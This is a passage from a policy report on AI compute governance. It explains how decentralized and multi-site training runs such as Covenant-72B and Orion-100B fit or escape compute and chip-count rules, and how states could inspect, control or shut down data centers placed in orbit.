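Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time training. Lidin and colleagues give a download speed of at most 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other participants would take about ten minutes, so the actual connections were probably much faster.

With the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this requirement, in which a coordinator collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and the others catch up later. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). In a simulation with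 eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

Another approach is to divide the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run that divided a model this way across 48 single-chip machines in five US data centers.

### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Where | Reported cost in efficiency |
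|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time | 5.5% of the time spent communicating |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Five US data centers | About 35% slower than at one site |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | Not given | Four US regions | Not given |
| Pluralis | 7.5 billion | Not given | More than 1,700 consumer GPUs worldwide | Not given |

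Pluralis, which builds software for training over the internet, used the weakest hardware of the four. Orion-100B has the most parameters, but it trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. Its developers stopped training after about two days to save money, so the run shows that the system works but not that it can produce a good model. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

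Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B that is:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The largest earlier training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Covenant-72B used a similar amount of compute to those earlier runs, and the largest conventional runs have probably grown since then.

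Researchers disagree about how much efficiency a training run loses when it is spread across sites. Epoch AI cites earlier DiLoCo results in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. It extrapolates that a run with 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a centralized one. But Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss of quality with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. A company with a few large sites would therefore probably lose little efficiency, while a network of thousands of volunteers could lose a lot. Nobody has published a test of either arrangement at the scale of the largest models.

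Epoch AI thinks internet connections are a smaller obstacle to decentralized training than gathering enough chips. Decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. Large companies have less reason to use the public internet because they can build their own sites and connect them with private fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines how a company might divide a 10-gigawatt training run among several sites, each of which would still be large enough to see from space.

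### Overseeing a training run with no main site

Dividing a training run among sites doesn't change its total compute, so it doesn't get around laws that count operations, such as the EU's AI Act. It can get around rules that count the chips at each site, which is why the US rule of November 2026 counts "linked data centers" together. But even that rule would miss a run like Covenant-72B. If each of its 20 participants used the minimum of eight B200 chips, at 36,000 TPP each, the whole network had:

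20 × 8 × 36,000 = 5,760,000 TPP

This is less than half the rule's threshold of 12,000,000.

A larger network could exceed the EU's threshold without any large data center. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The law would apply to its developer, but inspectors would have no main site to visit and might not know who the developer was.

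Some of the work in modern training is even easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and then learns from the successful ones. The machines that produce the attempts are doing inference, so they rarely need to communicate with each other. Prime Intellect, an American startup, used more than 800 such machines for its INTELLECT-2 model in 2025. Ansari also warns that developers can make a model more capable by letting it do more computation per answer, which doesn't add to the training compute that the law counts.

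These methods also weaken one proposed safeguard, a limit on the connections between machines, which Barnett and colleagues list among the controls that governments could place on data centers. Such a limit could allow enough communication to serve users but too little for conventional training. DiLoCo and its successors need so little communication that a limit would have to be much tighter to prevent training, and it might then interfere with ordinary services.

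Each host state's power depends on how the developer divided the work. Suppose a developer uses eight equal sites in eight countries. With Google's method, one country could close its site and the other seven would continue at about seven-eighths of the original speed. Google designed the method to survive equipment failures, but the software would respond the same way if police switched the machines off. In Google's main experiments, the coordinator could continue with an update from only one group of chips.

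Dividing the model's layers among participants gives some of them more power. Orion-100B was split into 16 parts with three copies of each, so the run would have stopped if all three machines holding any one part had left without being replaced.

The choice also affects the risk of theft. With DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the weights, so a thief could steal the whole model from any one of eight sites. In Orion-100B, each machine held only about a sixteenth of the model. A developer worried about a particular host state might prefer splitting the model this way, even though it is slower.

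A training run with many participants has more people who might notice a problem, and they can withdraw without a court order. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants over time, and its developers had to extend the training schedule because fewer joined than expected. But one participant leaving made little difference, because the system paid people to take part and kept spare participants ready. On average, 24 participants sent updates each round, and the system used updates from about 17. The participants also had little information about each other. Lidin and colleagues could not always tell how many people were behind the accounts they counted, because accounts can change hands.

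Even this network had central points where a government could intervene. Participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator chose which updates to accept. A US order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run wherever the participants were, at least until they found other storage. Google's method also depends on a coordinator. If someone shut the coordinator down, each site could continue training alone, but the sites' copies of the model would become increasingly different.

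### AI chips in orbit

Orbital data centers would run on sunlight, which is nearly constant in some orbits, and would need no land or grid connection. They would need large radiators to shed heat, because there is no air to carry it away.

The first data centers in orbit are tiny. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 computing satellites, which they said could together perform about 5,000 trillion operations per second. That is about as fast as two or three H100s if the figure refers to eight-bit operations. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100, which later ran a version of Google's Gemma model and trained a very small language model. The American company Axiom Space launched two small data center nodes in January 2026.

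The plans are far larger. ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab want about 2,800 satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites for AI computing. Google said in November 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. It estimated that orbital data centers could compete with those on the ground on energy costs only once launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s.

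### Which state has authority over a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of space as territory. Under Article VIII, the state that has registered a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, which makes that state the closest equivalent to a host state. Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and continually supervise those companies.

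A later treaty, the Registration Convention, allows only a "launching state" to register a satellite. That can be the state that launches it, the state that buys the launch, or the state whose territory or facility is used for the launch. If a Luxembourg company bought a launch from Florida, both Luxembourg and the United States could qualify, and they would have to agree on which one registered the satellite. A company might therefore choose a country with light regulation, much as shipowners do with ships.

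The United States would still have some control if Luxembourg registered the satellite. SpaceX or another American launch company would need a license from the Federal Aviation Administration, even for a launch from another country. The United States could also give orders to an American developer that rented the chips. Its export controls might be less useful, because they don't count launching a payload into space as an export, although they do count transferring ownership of the satellite to a Chinese buyer.

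### Inspection, repair, theft and shutdown in orbit

Inspectors could count an orbital data center's chips and seal its equipment before launch. After launch, nobody could easily add or remove chips, and ground radar could track the satellite. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit each other's installations on the Moon, but it gives no similar right to visit satellites in orbit, and few spacecraft could make such a visit.

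Outsiders could estimate a satellite's computing power from the size of its solar panels. Sunlight above the atmosphere provides about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter. If the panels convert 25% of that into electricity, a one-megawatt cluster of about 760 H100s would need:

1,000 ÷ (1.36 × 0.25) ≈ 2,900 square meters

That is comparable to the panels on the International Space Station. A developer could divide the chips among many smaller satellites connected by lasers, and observers would have to work out which satellites were part of the same system.

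Operators can update an orbiting data center's software from the ground but normally can't replace a broken chip. Radiation causes errors and gradually damages electronics, although Google found that its AI chips tolerated more radiation than they would receive in a shielded five-year mission. Memory was the most sensitive part, and an undetected error there could alter a model's answers or its logs.

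The clearest advantage of an orbital site is protection against theft. Soldiers can't enter it, and no technician can take out a disk or connect a second cable. But weights and commands still have to pass through computers on the ground, which hackers and insiders can reach. In February 2022 Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. They broke into the network that managed the modems and didn't need to touch the satellite. Someone could also tamper with the equipment before launch.

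Shutting down a data center in orbit depends heavily on its operator. A satellite has no connection to a power grid that officials could cut, so its chips could keep working as long as its solar panels and electronics did. International radio rules require satellites to be able to stop transmitting on command. Stopping transmissions would cut off users who depended on radio but wouldn't stop the computation, and the rules don't cover laser links. Destroying the satellite would endanger other satellites. Russia destroyed one of its own in a 2021 test, which created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

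Countries still have some authority over data centers in orbit because they can close the ground stations on their own territory. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one station for only about ten minutes at a time, so operators use stations in several countries or relay data through other satellites. Closing one country's stations would have little effect if the satellite could use others, but a group of countries acting together could isolate it.

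Governments have less control over small receivers. Iranians have used smuggled terminals to connect to SpaceX's Starlink satellites without their government's permission. The board that applies international radio rules sided with Iran, but many terminals continued to work. A country trying to block an AI model in orbit could face the same problem if users could reach the model directly.

Licensing authorities have the most influence before launch, when they can refuse permission unless the operator provides a reliable way to switch off the chips. They get further chances when operators replace their satellites, which often last only about five years in low orbit. An operator that ignored an order could keep its existing satellites running for a while, but it would need one of the few countries with launch capability to replace them.
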